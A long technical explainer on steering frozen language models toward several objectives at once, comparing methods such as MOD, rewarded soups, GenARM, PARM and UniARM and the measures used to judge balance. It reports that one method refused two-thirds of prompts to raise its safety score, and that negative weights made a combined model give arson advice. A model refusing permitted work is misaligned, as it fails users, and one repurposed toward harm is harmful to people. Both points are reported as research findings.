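# Steering a frozen language model toward several objectives at once, and keeping the trade-offs balanced

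## What it means to steer a frozen model toward several objectives

Test-time alignment is a family of techniques for changing what a language model writes without changing the model itself. It is also called inference-time or decoding-time alignment. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each of its tokens. Ordinary training changes the parameters that produce these probabilities. Test-time alignment leaves the parameters unchanged (the model is *frozen*) and uses a separate score to rate possible continuations during generation, so that high-scoring ones become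 more likely.

People usually want an answer to have several qualities, such as being helpful, short and safe. Each quality is an *objective* with its own score, and choosing an answer requires combining the scores. The common method is to multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results. When the objectives conflict, a thorough but far too long answer can easily have the highest total, because its high helpfulness score makes up for its low conciseness score.

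One could instead retrain the model toward the desired mixture of objectives. In *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that training-time methods often need another costly round whenever someone adds an objective or changes the balance. The position paper *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* calls retraining a large model for each configuration of preferences infeasible. Steering can also require training only a much smaller model. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model with 7 billion parameters and used it to steer a frozen model with 65 billion, which many research groups could not afford to train. However, steering slows generation. In *Swiss-Knife*, a system built by Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), swapping one objective for another takes 0.05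 milliseconds, but with three objectives the system generates text at less than a tenth of the frozen model's speed.

### The basic rule

Most steering methods start from one optimisation problem. Write p₀(y | x) for the frozen model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and r(x, y) for the reward, a number that is higher for better answers. The aim is a new distribution p over answers that earns a high average reward and stays close to p₀:

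maximise E_p[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

KL(p ‖ p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under p of log(p / p₀). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The number β, always positive, sets the price of separation. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) gives the well-known solution:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If we call the right-hand side p\*, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p\*) for any p. The first term does not depend on p, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero at p = p\*, so p\* is the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with p₀ as the prior belief about what to write and exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward.

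For several objectives, replace r by a weighted sum. With rewards r₁ to r_k and *preference weights* w₁ to w_k, which are non-negative and usually sum to one, the new probability is proportional to

p₀(y | x) · exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k) / β)

The weights set the direction of steering, and β sets its strength. A very large β leaves the frozen model's behavior almost unchanged, while a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Chen and colleagues call this constant τ, while *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses λ, which corresponds to 1/β. The values mean little outside their own set-up, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

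The KL penalty is needed because rewards are imperfect measures of what people want. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes over-optimisation, in which a model adapts too far to one reward and gets worse outside the conditions it learned in. Karmakar and colleagues describe a similar problem in steering, where probability concentrates on a pattern of text that a reward model scores too highly. The penalty limits the damage by keeping the steered distribution close to p₀.

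Because the formula multiplies by p₀, an answer that the frozen model would never write keeps a probability of zero however high its reward. Steering therefore only redistributes probability among answers the model can already produce. Adding a constant to every score for one objective does not change the steered distribution, because the same factor appears in Z(x) and cancels. The zero point of a reward scale therefore has no effect on the steering rule, but it does affect several measures of balance.

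### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a frozen model could give any of four answers to a question, and each answer has two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for conciseness.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Conciseness | Sum at equal weights | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.620 | 0.62 |
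| D | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.30 |

One answer *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. No answer in the table dominates another, because each is more concise but less helpful than the one above it. All four therefore lie on the *Pareto front*, the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

A, B and C are all on the front, so choosing among them takes a further rule. Weighting the two scores equally selects A. Requiring conciseness of at least 0.5 and then taking the most helpful answer selects B. Taking the answer whose lower score is highest selects C. Each rule is a reasonable reading of "balanced", so the system isn't fully specified until its builder says which one is meant. Changing the weights can't select B or C, because both lie in a dent in the front, where no weighted sum reaches its maximum.

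The same answers show what β does. If the frozen model is equally likely to write any of them and the objectives' weights are equal, the probability of A rises from 25% to only about 26% at β = 1, but to 34% at β = 0.1 and 91% at β = 0.01. If the frozen model instead favours B over A by six to one, B is still well ahead at β = 0.1, and only at β = 0.01 does A become about twice as likely as B. Lopsided answers from a steered model may therefore reflect the objectives' weights, or β may be so large that the frozen model's original preferences still dominate.

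### Where to intervene

The rule is defined over whole answers, but it cannot be applied to them directly because computing Z(x) requires a sum over every possible text, which *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* notes is intractable. Practical methods instead approximate the rule at one of three points.

The finest level of steering is the individual token. At every position, the software adjusts the frozen model's next-token probabilities and then chooses a token. Chen and colleagues adjust only the 50 most probable tokens. Token-level steering gives the most frequent control, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and a score for every candidate at every position.

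A coarser method selects whole blocks of text. In the main experiments of Son and colleagues, the frozen model writes 16 alternative continuations of 16 tokens each. The software scores them, keeps the one with the highest weighted value, and repeats from there. Because the candidates come from the frozen model, the text stays fairly close to what the model would have written on its own, even though the final selection has no KL term.

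When the block is as long as the whole answer, the method becomes best-of-K, which generates K complete answers, scores them, and returns the best. This requires no access to the model's probabilities, but it can't keep an answer's strong opening while replacing a rambling second half.

Finer control requires many more scores. For a 512-token answer with 16 candidates at each step, choosing token by token takes 8,192 scores, choosing in blocks of 16 tokens takes 512, and best-of-K takes 16. Finer control also tends to steer more strongly. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, Son and colleagues found that every block-wise method they compared did worse as blocks grew beyond 16 tokens. On UltraFeedback, however, with five objectives, the weakest one improved most with blocks of 16 or 32 tokens and less with blocks of 4. They suspect that the scoring models cannot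 reliably tell such short fragments apart. If so, the best block size depends partly on the scoring models.

### Where the scores come from

The scores most commonly come from a *reward model*, which is usually a language model adapted to output a number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model of such comparisons, the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, so training determines these differences but not the zero point. Developers train a separate reward model for each objective, using comparisons made for that objective.

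Reward models of this kind learn from finished answers, so they suit best-of-K but little else. Lin and colleagues point out that these models often score half-written text inaccurately, because an answer can look unhelpful merely for being incomplete. Finishing the text for every candidate before scoring it avoids this problem but makes generation much slower.

A *value function* predicts the final score from a partial answer. Son and colleagues define it as the expected reward if the frozen model writes the rest. They train one for each objective by having the frozen model write answers, scoring the finished answers with a reward model, and fitting the value function to that score at every intermediate position. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calls value functions arguably the most principled way to judge partial answers, but a trained one is an estimate.

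Applied exactly to each token, the basic rule multiplies the token's frozen probability by the average of exp(r/β) over possible endings. Using the expected reward gives exp(average r/β) instead, which is also not quite the same. Suppose one opening always leads to an answer worth 0.6, and another leads to an answer worth either 1 or 0 with equal chance. The safe opening has the higher expected reward, 0.6 compared with 0.5. But at β = 0.1 the exact multipliers are roughly 400 for the safe opening and 11,000 for the risky one, because further steering could still pick out the good ending. A value function based on the frozen model finishing alone does not account for this later steering. The difference is small for short stretches and gentle steering.

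A *token-level reward model* avoids the forecast by scoring each possible next token directly. GenARM, a method that Lin and colleagues build on, uses a second language model for this and takes the logarithm of its next-token probability as the reward. Training on pairs of answers makes the summed log-probability higher for the preferred ones. The rule then multiplies the frozen model's probability for each token by the second model's probability raised to the power 1/β. With several objectives, each scoring model's exponent is its weight divided by β. *MATO* (2026), which lets users state objectives in plain language ("use concise language"), argues that training a token-level model for each preference becomes expensive when users keep thinking of new ones.

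Scores can also come from the frozen model itself. The software computes the probability of a continuation with and without an instruction such as "be concise" in the prompt, then takes the logarithm of the ratio. Text that the instruction makes more likely gets a positive score. *REAR* (2026) derives a reward of this sort and uses it to rank complete answers and to guide generation at the boundaries between segments. The simple log-ratio is exact only for a complete answer; for single tokens, further value-function terms remain. This method doesn't require training a scorer, but the score will be unreliable if the model interprets "concise" poorly.

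### Measuring balance

Whichever scores guide the generation, the measures used to judge the outcome favor different things. The *worst-case reward* is the lowest score across the objectives. The last column of the table shows it for the four answers, and C has the highest. It ignores the scores on the other objectives, so an answer scoring (0.62, 0.62) ties with one scoring (0.62, 0.99). It also assumes that all objectives are scored on a common scale. Adding 0.2 to every conciseness score doesn't change the steering rule's output, but B then has the highest worst-case reward instead of C.

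The order of averaging also matters. A method can report the mean over prompts of each answer's lowest score, or it can average each objective first and report the lowest average. Son and colleagues do the latter in their UltraFeedback comparison, where safety has the lowest of the five averages. A method that gives answer A to half its prompts and answer D to the other half has averages of 0.625 and 0.675. Its lowest average is therefore 0.625, slightly better than that of a method that always gives C. Yet every answer it produces is lopsided, and the mean of the lowest scores is 0.35. The mean of the lowest scores is therefore the better measure when the goal is to give each user a balanced answer.

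The *worst-case win rate* is computed from individual answers. For each test prompt, Son and colleagues count a win if the steered answer's lowest score is higher than that of an answer from the frozen model. The win rate is the share of prompts won, over about a thousand prompts per dataset. It is robust to a few extreme scores, but it doesn't record how large a win is or which objective scored lowest. For example, if the frozen model gives D (lowest score 0.30) and the steered model gives A (lowest score 0.40), the steered model wins, even though conciseness falls from 0.95 to 0.40.

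The *harmonic mean* combines all the objectives and drops sharply when any score is low. For k positive scores, it is k divided by the sum of their reciprocals. By this measure C comes first with 0.620, followed by B with 0.615 and A, the winner at equal weights, with 0.563. Karmakar and colleagues chose it because a model can raise its safety score simply by refusing to answer. In their experiment on quality, safety and honesty, the safest method was MOD, which mixes the next-token distributions of several separately trained models. It scored 0.991 on safety but refused 66.6% of the prompts and scored only 0.348 on quality. Its harmonic mean was 0.474, against 0.750 for the unsteered frozen model. The harmonic mean has no place for a user's weights, so it gives a lower score to uneven results even when the user wants short answers above all. It also depends on the zero point of the scale.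 Adding 1 to all eight scores in the example puts both A and B ahead of C.

*Hypervolume*, or HV, scores a set of results as a whole. A typical experiment runs a method under many preference weights and averages the rewards over the test prompts, which gives one point per setting. Lin and colleagues used 11 settings for two objectives and 36 for three. *Merge and Guide* (2025) describes HV as the total volume covered by the boxes drawn from a chosen reference point to each result, counting overlaps once. With two objectives, this volume is an area. If the reference point is the origin, the four answers cover 0.633, and without C they would cover 0.595. A larger HV can mean that the results are better or that they are more widely spread, and HV alone doesn't show which.

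The choice of reference point can decide the ranking. Measured individually from the origin, B covers an area of 0.400, C 0.384 and A 0.380. If the reference point is instead (0.30, 0.40), the lowest score on each objective, C covers 0.070, B 0.050 and A nothing. *Panacea* (2024), an earlier work on training models for several preferences, requires a fixed point that every result dominates. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) takes the lowest score on each objective among all the methods it compares and subtracts a tenth of the range. Under that convention, adding one very bad method to the comparison changes the HV of all the others.

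The *mean inner product*, or MIP, measures how well the results match what users requested. It is the inner product of the rewards obtained and the preference weights, which *Merge and Guide* describes as a weighted sum of rewards, averaged over the preference settings. Fixed-weight steering aims to increase this same sum, which can be high even when the rewards are lopsided. At equal weights, a result of (4, 0) scores 2 and (1.5, 1.5) scores 1.5, so MIP ranks the lopsided result higher. HV measured from the origin reverses the order, with scores of 0 and 2.25. The objective with the widest range of scores can also dominate MIP, although shifting an objective's zero point doesn't change how MIP ranks methods.

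HV has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't depend on which request led to which result. Suppose a method returns (3, 1) when the user cares only about the first objective and (1, 3) when the user cares only about the second. Its HV is 5 and its MIP is 3. If the two results are swapped, so that everyone gets the reverse of what they asked for, the HV is still 5 but the MIP drops to 1.

The two measures can rank methods differently in practice, so a paper that reports only one can give a misleading comparison. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, Lin and colleagues measured an HV of 99.34 for GenARM and 89.96 for MOD, but a MIP of 0.80 for GenARM and 2.15 for MOD. GenARM's results covered more of the space, but MOD's matched the requested weights far better. Lin and colleagues attribute GenARM's poorer match to its scoring models, which were trained separately and can conflict when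 added together.

For the same reasons, percentage gains deserve some suspicion. *UniARM* (2026), which trains one token-level reward model for all objectives, reports improvements of 18.5% in HV and 30.2% in MIP on a safety task. Even with the same generated text, choosing a different reference point would change the HV percentage, and moving the zero point of the reward scales would change the MIP percentage.

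Both measures also pool all the preference settings, which can hide a group of users whom the method serves badly. *Which Preferences to Train On?* therefore reports the *minimum scalarised return*, which is the lowest weighted sum across the settings, and the *preference gap*, which is the distance between the best-served and worst-served settings. These two measures concern the worst-served preference, whereas the worst-case reward concerns the worst-served objective. A user with equal weights who receives (4, 0) therefore counts as well served under the minimum scalarised return, despite the score of 0 on the second objective. A small preference gap may also only mean that a method serves everyone equally badly.

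## Combining the objectives with fixed weights

The usual first approach is a weighted sum of the objectives, with preference weights that stay fixed throughout an answer. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) calls the same sum the typical approach to training a model for several preferences.

A builder can either tune a full copy of the language model for each objective or train small reward models that run alongside a frozen one, and this choice affects the cost more than any other. Published methods also differ in where they use the weights. Some apply them to output probabilities, some apply them to the parameters of the tuned models, and others give them to a reward model as an input.

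### Multiplying the outputs of tuned models

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced multi-objective decoding (MOD), which uses a separate copy of one language model tuned for each objective. During generation, every copy computes probabilities for the next token. MOD raises each probability to the power of that objective's weight, multiplies the results for each token across the copies, and picks the token with the highest product.

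Suppose only two tokens are possible. A copy tuned for helpfulness gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while a copy tuned for conciseness gives them 0.3 and 0.7. At equal weights, the products are √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.49 and √(0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.37. Dividing each by their sum gives combined probabilities of about 0.57 and 0.43, so the software picks the first token. With weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on conciseness, the combined probabilities are about 0.46 and 0.54, so it picks the second.

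The product follows from the KL-penalised objective. If tuning has fully succeeded, the copy for objective i is the optimum for its own reward:

p_i(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r_i(x, y) / β) / Z_i(x)

Here p₀ is the model before tuning. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

r_i(x, y) = β log(p_i(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) + β log Z_i(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it does not affect the choice between answers. Putting these rewards into the rule for a weighted sum gives a probability proportional to

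p₀ · (p₁ / p₀)^w₁ · … · (p_k / p₀)^w_k

When the weights sum to one, p₀ cancels and only p₁^w₁ · … · p_k^w_k remains. MOD therefore needs no reward model during generation.

β has also disappeared from the formula, because the strength of steering was settled when the copies were tuned. A builder who wants stronger or weaker steering has to bring p₀ back into the product. The cancellation also assumes the same β for every copy. If one copy was tuned with half the β of the others, its objective counts twice as much as its weight suggests.

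The derivation is exact only for complete answers. Choosing each token exactly would require multiplying the product above by a second factor, which is smaller when the copies' distributions differ more over the text that follows. MOD leaves this factor out, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may lower quality. Tuning is also imperfect in practice, but they prove that if each copy's log-probabilities are within L of the ideal ones, the combined distribution has a KL divergence of at most 2e^C · L from the ideal combination. C limits how far both the real and ideal copies have moved from p₀, so small tuning errors have only a small effect as long as the copies remain fairly close to the original model.

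Multiplying the copies' probabilities helps to find compromises more than averaging them does. Suppose two copies give three tokens the probabilities (0.60, 0.01, 0.39) and (0.01, 0.60, 0.39). The plain average gives the third token 39%, compared with 30.5% for each of the others. The geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities with a weight of one half on each copy, gives it 72% after rescaling, because each of the other tokens is very unlikely under one of the copies. Multiplying does not guarantee balance, since a copy with very confident probabilities can still outweigh the rest.

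In their main three-objective test, Shi and colleagues tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They compared MOD with rewarded soups, which averages the copies' parameters. At equal weights, MOD's weighted score was 0.44 and rewarded soups' was 0.39, a 12.8% improvement for MOD. MOD also scored higher in seven of ten mixed weightings. Rewarded soups scored higher in the other three, where helpfulness had the highest weight or shared it.

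The separate scores at equal weights are less favourable to MOD:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

MOD has a higher total reward than rewarded soups but a lower worst-case reward, 0.15 against 0.22. The three reward models use different scales, so this comparison could mislead. But the order stays the same if each objective is rescaled so that the worst of the three tuned copies scores 0 and the best scores 1. The lowest scores are then about 0.36 for MOD and 0.43 for rewarded soups. A builder who cares about the weakest objective would therefore choose rewarded soups, while one who cares about the sum would choose MOD.

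MOD can also combine models of different sizes if they share a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general answer quality. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone, and it also did better on mathematics, reasoning and toxicity. With nearly equal weights, however, the coding score fell to 22.0, below that of every model in the mixture. A mixture therefore needs testing at the weights people will use.

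The weights can be negative. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, which still sum to one, the average harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the system gave enthusiastic advice on arson. A model tuned to be harmless can therefore be used to make another system harmful, so a service that accepts weights from users should reject negative ones.

### Averaging parameters instead

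*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) also tunes one copy of the model per objective, but combines the copies into a single model before generation. The combined model's parameters are λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_kθ_k, where θ₁ to θ_k are the copies' parameters and the coefficients λ are non-negative and sum to one. This model is the same size as the original, so generation takes no more compute than usual, whereas MOD has to run all k copies for every token.

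It isn't obvious that this should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues hypothesize that an averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the same average of the separate models' scores, and that varying λ traces out the Pareto front. They expect both to hold when all the copies start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it.

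Their experiments mostly support this. They tuned LLaMA-7B to write summaries in two separate runs, one rewarding completeness and the other factual accuracy. They then compared averages of the two models with models retrained for each weighting, using hypervolume measured from an ideal point, where lower is better. Rewarded soups came close to retraining on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and did slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

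Shi and colleagues prove that averaging has no general guarantee, and they give an example of how it can fail. Part of a transformer's attention calculation multiplies two learned matrices. Reversing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, just as (−3) × (−4) equals 3 × 4. But averaging 3 with −3 and 4 with −4 gives two zeros, whose product is zero. When they reversed these signs in the last two layers of one model, that model behaved the same but the averaged models became clearly worse. The change did not affect MOD, which uses only the models' outputs. Copies tuned briefly from a common start are unlikely to differ this drastically, but the example shows why rewarded soups requires copies with the same architecture and starting point, while MOD requires only a shared tokenizer.

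The coefficients also reflect preferences less directly than MOD's weights do. Setting λ equal to the preference weights is a reasonable start, but Shi and colleagues point out that the best λ may depend on those weights in a complicated way. Rame and colleagues suggest choosing λ on validation examples if necessary.

### Guiding one large frozen model

Both methods require tuning a full-size model for every objective. Shi and colleagues describe a variant of MOD that avoids this by tuning copies of a small model and using them to steer a large frozen one. This variant multiplies the tuned copies' probabilities as before, divides by the untuned small model's probability, and multiplies by the large model's probability.

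The division isolates what tuning changed. Suppose the small tuned copies combine to (0.57, 0.43), as in the earlier example, and the small untuned model gives (0.6, 0.4). Tuning has made the second token slightly more likely. If the large model gives (0.5, 0.5), the result is about (0.47, 0.53). The second token now has the higher probability, even though the first does in the small models.

GenARM (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for the untuned small model by using log-probabilities directly as token-level rewards. Xu and colleagues show that this does not limit which rewards can be used for steering, even though log-probabilities can never be positive and the probabilities must sum to one. For any reward r(x, y), they define a distribution proportional to exp(r(x, y)). Its logarithm differs from r only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and such a shift does not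 affect steering. As with MOD, the argument concerns complete answers, so applying the rule to each token remains an approximation.

With a frozen model and a reward model of 7 billion parameters each, GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while Transfer-Q, which extends the text after each candidate token before scoring it, took 130.5 seconds. A small reward model can also guide a much larger language model. On a general test of instruction-following, a 7-billion-parameter reward model closed more than 70% of the gap between an untuned 70-billion-parameter model and a version of it tuned on preference data.

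Xu and colleagues tested GenARM on two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model for each from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, using PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset of 10,000 questions. They used GPT-4 to judge the steered answers to 500 prompts. GenARM achieved better trade-offs than rewarded soups and did about as well as retraining for each weighting. One prompt asked how to post tweets that look as if they come from the president. A model tuned only for helpfulness explained how, and one tuned only for harmlessness refused. GenARM with equal coefficients warned against impersonation and suggested a parody account.

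In this experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the helpfulness coefficient plus 0.2 times the harmlessness coefficient equal to one, instead of making the two coefficients sum to one. The harmlessness coefficient was therefore 5 when the helpfulness coefficient was 0. The usable range of weights had to suit the scales of the two reward models, and the overall strength of steering changed as the coefficients varied.

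### One reward model for every weighting

PARM, from Lin and colleagues, responds to two faults in GenARM. GenARM needs more computation as objectives are added, because the number of reward models running beside the frozen model grows. It also trains those reward models separately.

Equal weights need not give the objectives equal influence when the reward models are trained separately, because the size of each model's reward margins depends on how its training happened to go. Suppose answer A is more helpful and answer B more concise. The helpfulness model's reward is 6 points higher for A, while the conciseness model's reward is 2 points higher for B. With equal weights of 0.5, A leads by 2 points, and B overtakes it only when conciseness has a weight above 0.75.

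PARM instead trains a single reward model that takes the weights as an input. Each training step draws a random set of weights and sets the model's parameters accordingly. It computes the usual loss on answer pairs for each objective, adds the losses using these weights, and updates the model. In the example, if helpfulness has a weight of 0.8, the total loss on this pair is lowest when the model gives A an 80% chance of beating B; at equal weights, it is lowest at 50%. The model thus learns how large the margin between answers should be for each set of weights. During generation, this one reward model, set to the user's weights, steers the frozen model.

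Making billions of parameters depend on a few weights would be impractical, so PARM changes only a small addition to the model. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique that leaves a large matrix of parameters unchanged and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, with nearly 17 million entries, an addition of rank 8 has only 65,536 trainable numbers. PARM inserts a small square matrix W between the two, which gives:

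θ(w) = θ₀ + s · B · W(w) · A

Here θ₀ is the original matrix, s is a scaling constant and w is the vector of preference weights. W has two blocks. One is the same for every w and learns what the objectives share. A single linear layer computes the other from w. With two objectives and blocks of four rows and four columns, W adds 48 trainable numbers to the 65,536. GenARM would need two separate additions, or 131,072 numbers.

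Lin and colleagues prove that BWA can use r² independent components at rank r, while ordinary LoRA has only r. This gives no advantage for one fixed set of weights, because W could be multiplied into B. It helps when W changes while B and A stay the same, because one compact model can then represent many trade-offs.

### Modulating shared features

*UniARM* identifies a fault in PARM's division into two blocks. The shared block may pick up features that belong to one objective, and the weight-dependent block may fail to separate the objectives. This *entanglement* would make the output respond unpredictably to a change in the weights.

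The evidence for this is two example prompts, which illustrate erratic control but don't establish that entangled features cause it. On one prompt, which asks how to vandalise a classroom, PARM's helpfulness score jumps from 3.75 to 11.13 as the weight on helpfulness falls from 0.6 to 0.5, then drops to −3.64 at 0.4. UniARM's scores change more gradually but also move the wrong way in places, with helpfulness rising from −1.79 to 1.56 as its weight falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

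UniARM extracts one set of features for all objectives and then adjusts them to the weights. It begins with a short description of each objective, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing." The reward model's embedding layer, which turns text into vectors, produces a vector for each description, and the preference weights combine these into a single vector. From this, UniARM computes a scaling vector γ and a shift vector η. If h is a layer's shared output, the adjusted output is

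(1 + γ) ⊙ h + η

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. When γ and η are close to zero, the features pass through almost unchanged, which helps to keep early training stable. The software can build the scaling and shift into the parameters before generation starts, so UniARM runs as fast as PARM.

UniARM also adds a term to the training loss. For each objective, PARM's loss uses a label that records which answer is better but not by how much. For the extra term, open-source reward models score both answers on every objective, and the scores are combined into one overall label using the preference weights. If answer A is far more helpful and answer B is only slightly more concise, this label favours A at equal weights, while PARM's loss would treat the pair as a tie.

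### Results for PARM and UniARM

Both methods have results on the same safety task, which uses 8,000 training and 1,500 test examples from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. The reward models start from Alpaca-7B and guide either a frozen Alpaca-7B or a frozen Alpaca-65B. Separate, publicly available reward models score the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the table, "MOD (small)" is the variant that steers a large model with small tuned ones.

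| Frozen model | Method | HV, Lin and colleagues | MIP, Lin and colleagues | HV, *UniARM* | MIP, *UniARM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Rewarded soups | 69.79 | 1.40 | 68.54 | 1.61 |
| 7B | MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 88.73 | 2.36 |
| 7B | GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| 7B | PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| 7B | UniARM | – | – | 129.16 | 3.58 |
| 65B | MOD (small) | 96.57 | 2.94 | – | – |
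| 65B | GenARM | 114.76 | 1.81 | 111.72 | 1.99 |
| 65B | PARM | 121.73 | 3.46 | 120.85 | 3.52 |
| 65B | UniARM | – | – | 131.81 | 3.76 |

In the 7B rows, rewarded soups and MOD use tuned copies of Alpaca-7B, so only the other three methods leave that model frozen. PARM beats GenARM on both measures in both sets of experiments, and UniARM beats PARM. UniARM's MIP is 30% higher than PARM's with the frozen 7B model but only 7% higher with the frozen 65B model.

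The exact margins are uncertain because GenARM's MIP with the 7B model is 0.80 in one set of experiments and 1.78 in the other, although both use the same base model, dataset and β. That 0.98 gap is larger than UniARM's 0.83 lead over PARM. One known difference between the experiments is the maximum answer length, which was 1,024 tokens for Lin and colleagues and 512 for UniARM.

GenARM may also be at a disadvantage in this comparison because its coefficients sum to one, so the harmlessness coefficient never exceeds 1, whereas Xu and colleagues used values up to 5. If the harmlessness reward model needs a large coefficient to have much effect, GenARM will match requests for harmlessness poorly. Tuning the range of coefficients might close part of the gap, though a method that doesn't need such tuning is easier to use.

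Removing parts of the methods helps explain the gains. When Lin and colleagues gave PARM's whole capacity to the weight-dependent block, HV fell from 113.38 to 104.42 and MIP from 2.59 to 2.38, so the shared block is useful. UniARM's new architecture reached an HV of 123.53 and an MIP of 3.23 without the extra loss term, and 129.16 and 3.58 with it. PARM was trained without that term, so the architecture accounts for a gain of about 17% in MIP, and the change in the loss accounts for the rest of the reported 30%. Open-source reward models both label UniARM's training pairs and score its answers, so these results measure performance on automatic scorers, and people might judge the answers differently.

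A second task adds humour as a third objective and uses HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations collected by Anthropic. The two groups used different models, so their scores cannot be compared. Lin and colleagues trained reward models with 1.1 billion parameters to guide LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. PARM reached an HV of 82.12 and an MIP of 1.42, compared with GenARM's 44.38 and 0.93. In the UniARM experiments, reward models based on Tulu-2-7B guided the frozen Tulu-2-13B. UniARM's HV was 125.62 against PARM's 119.16, and its MIP was 1.34 against 1.21.

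Lin and colleagues describe PARM, which uses a single reward model, as k times faster than GenARM for k objectives. That speedup can only apply to the reward models' share of the computation, so the total time saved is large only when the reward models are a substantial fraction of the frozen model's size. In the same experiments, generating 512 tokens with 1.1-billion-parameter reward models took 39.0 seconds with PARM and 48.4 with GenARM, a reduction of about a fifth. With Tulu-2-7B guiding Tulu-2-13B, PARM cut the time for 128 tokens from 18.6 seconds to 8.7.

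### What a new objective costs

Objectives tend to change once a system is in use. For example, a team may start with helpfulness and safety and later find that the answers are too long.

| Method | Training for k objectives | Models running for each token | Adding an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | k full-size models | 1 full-size model | Tune one more full-size model from the same start |
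| MOD | k full-size models | k full-size models | Tune one more full-size model |
| MOD (small) | k small models | The frozen model, k small tuned models and 1 small untuned model | Tune one more small model |
| GenARM | k small reward models | The frozen model and k reward models | Train one more reward model |
| PARM | 1 small reward model | The frozen model and 1 reward model | Retrain the reward model on all objectives |
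| UniARM | 1 small reward model | The frozen model and 1 reward model | Retrain the reward model on all objectives |

GenARM is the easiest of the frozen-model methods to extend to a new objective, because the existing reward models don't change. The builder still has to retune the weights, since the new reward model's rewards may be on a different scale. PARM's linear layer has one input for each objective, so adding an objective changes the layer, and the model must learn the new objective's trade-offs with all the others. The builder therefore has to keep the preference data for the old objectives.

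UniARM's input stays the same size however many descriptions go into it. In principle, a builder could write a description of a new objective and use it immediately. But the experiments cover only objectives that were part of training, so it is safest to assume that a new one needs its own data and another round of training. *MATO*'s criticism of the resources that token-level reward models need for new preferences therefore applies to all three methods, although retraining a small reward model takes far less compute than retraining a large language model.

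Separate reward models are more practical for a first build whose objectives are still changing. They also let a developer inspect each objective's score, whereas PARM and UniARM output only one combined reward. Chen and colleagues still used one token-level reward model per objective in 2026, after PARM had appeared, because their method needs a separate reward for each objective at every token. A jointly trained model makes more sense once the list of objectives has settled and running several reward models has become a problem.

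## Finding out why an objective is being sacrificed

A system that weights helpfulness and conciseness equally may still write answers that are far too long. Raising the weight on conciseness fixes only some of the possible faults. The fault may be geometric, meaning that balanced answers exist but no weights select them, so changing the weights makes the system jump from rambling answers to curt ones. The conciseness scores may also vary so little that they hardly affect the choice of answer, even with half the weight. Or the objectives may conflict because nearly everything helpful that the frozen model writes is also long. One system can have all of these faults, and each needs a different repair.

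### Answers that no weights can select

The four answers in the earlier example had these scores for helpfulness and conciseness: A (0.95, 0.40), B (0.80, 0.50), C (0.62, 0.62) and D (0.30, 0.95). If helpfulness has weight w and conciseness has 1 − w, their weighted sums are:

- A: 0.40 + 0.55w
- B: 0.50 + 0.30w
- C: 0.62
- D: 0.95 − 0.65w

B beats A only when w is below 0.40 and beats D only when w is above about 0.47, so no weight lets B beat both. The same is true of C, which beats A only when w is below 0.40 and beats D only when w is above about 0.51. B and C therefore never win. A wins when w is above about 0.46, and D wins when w is below that.

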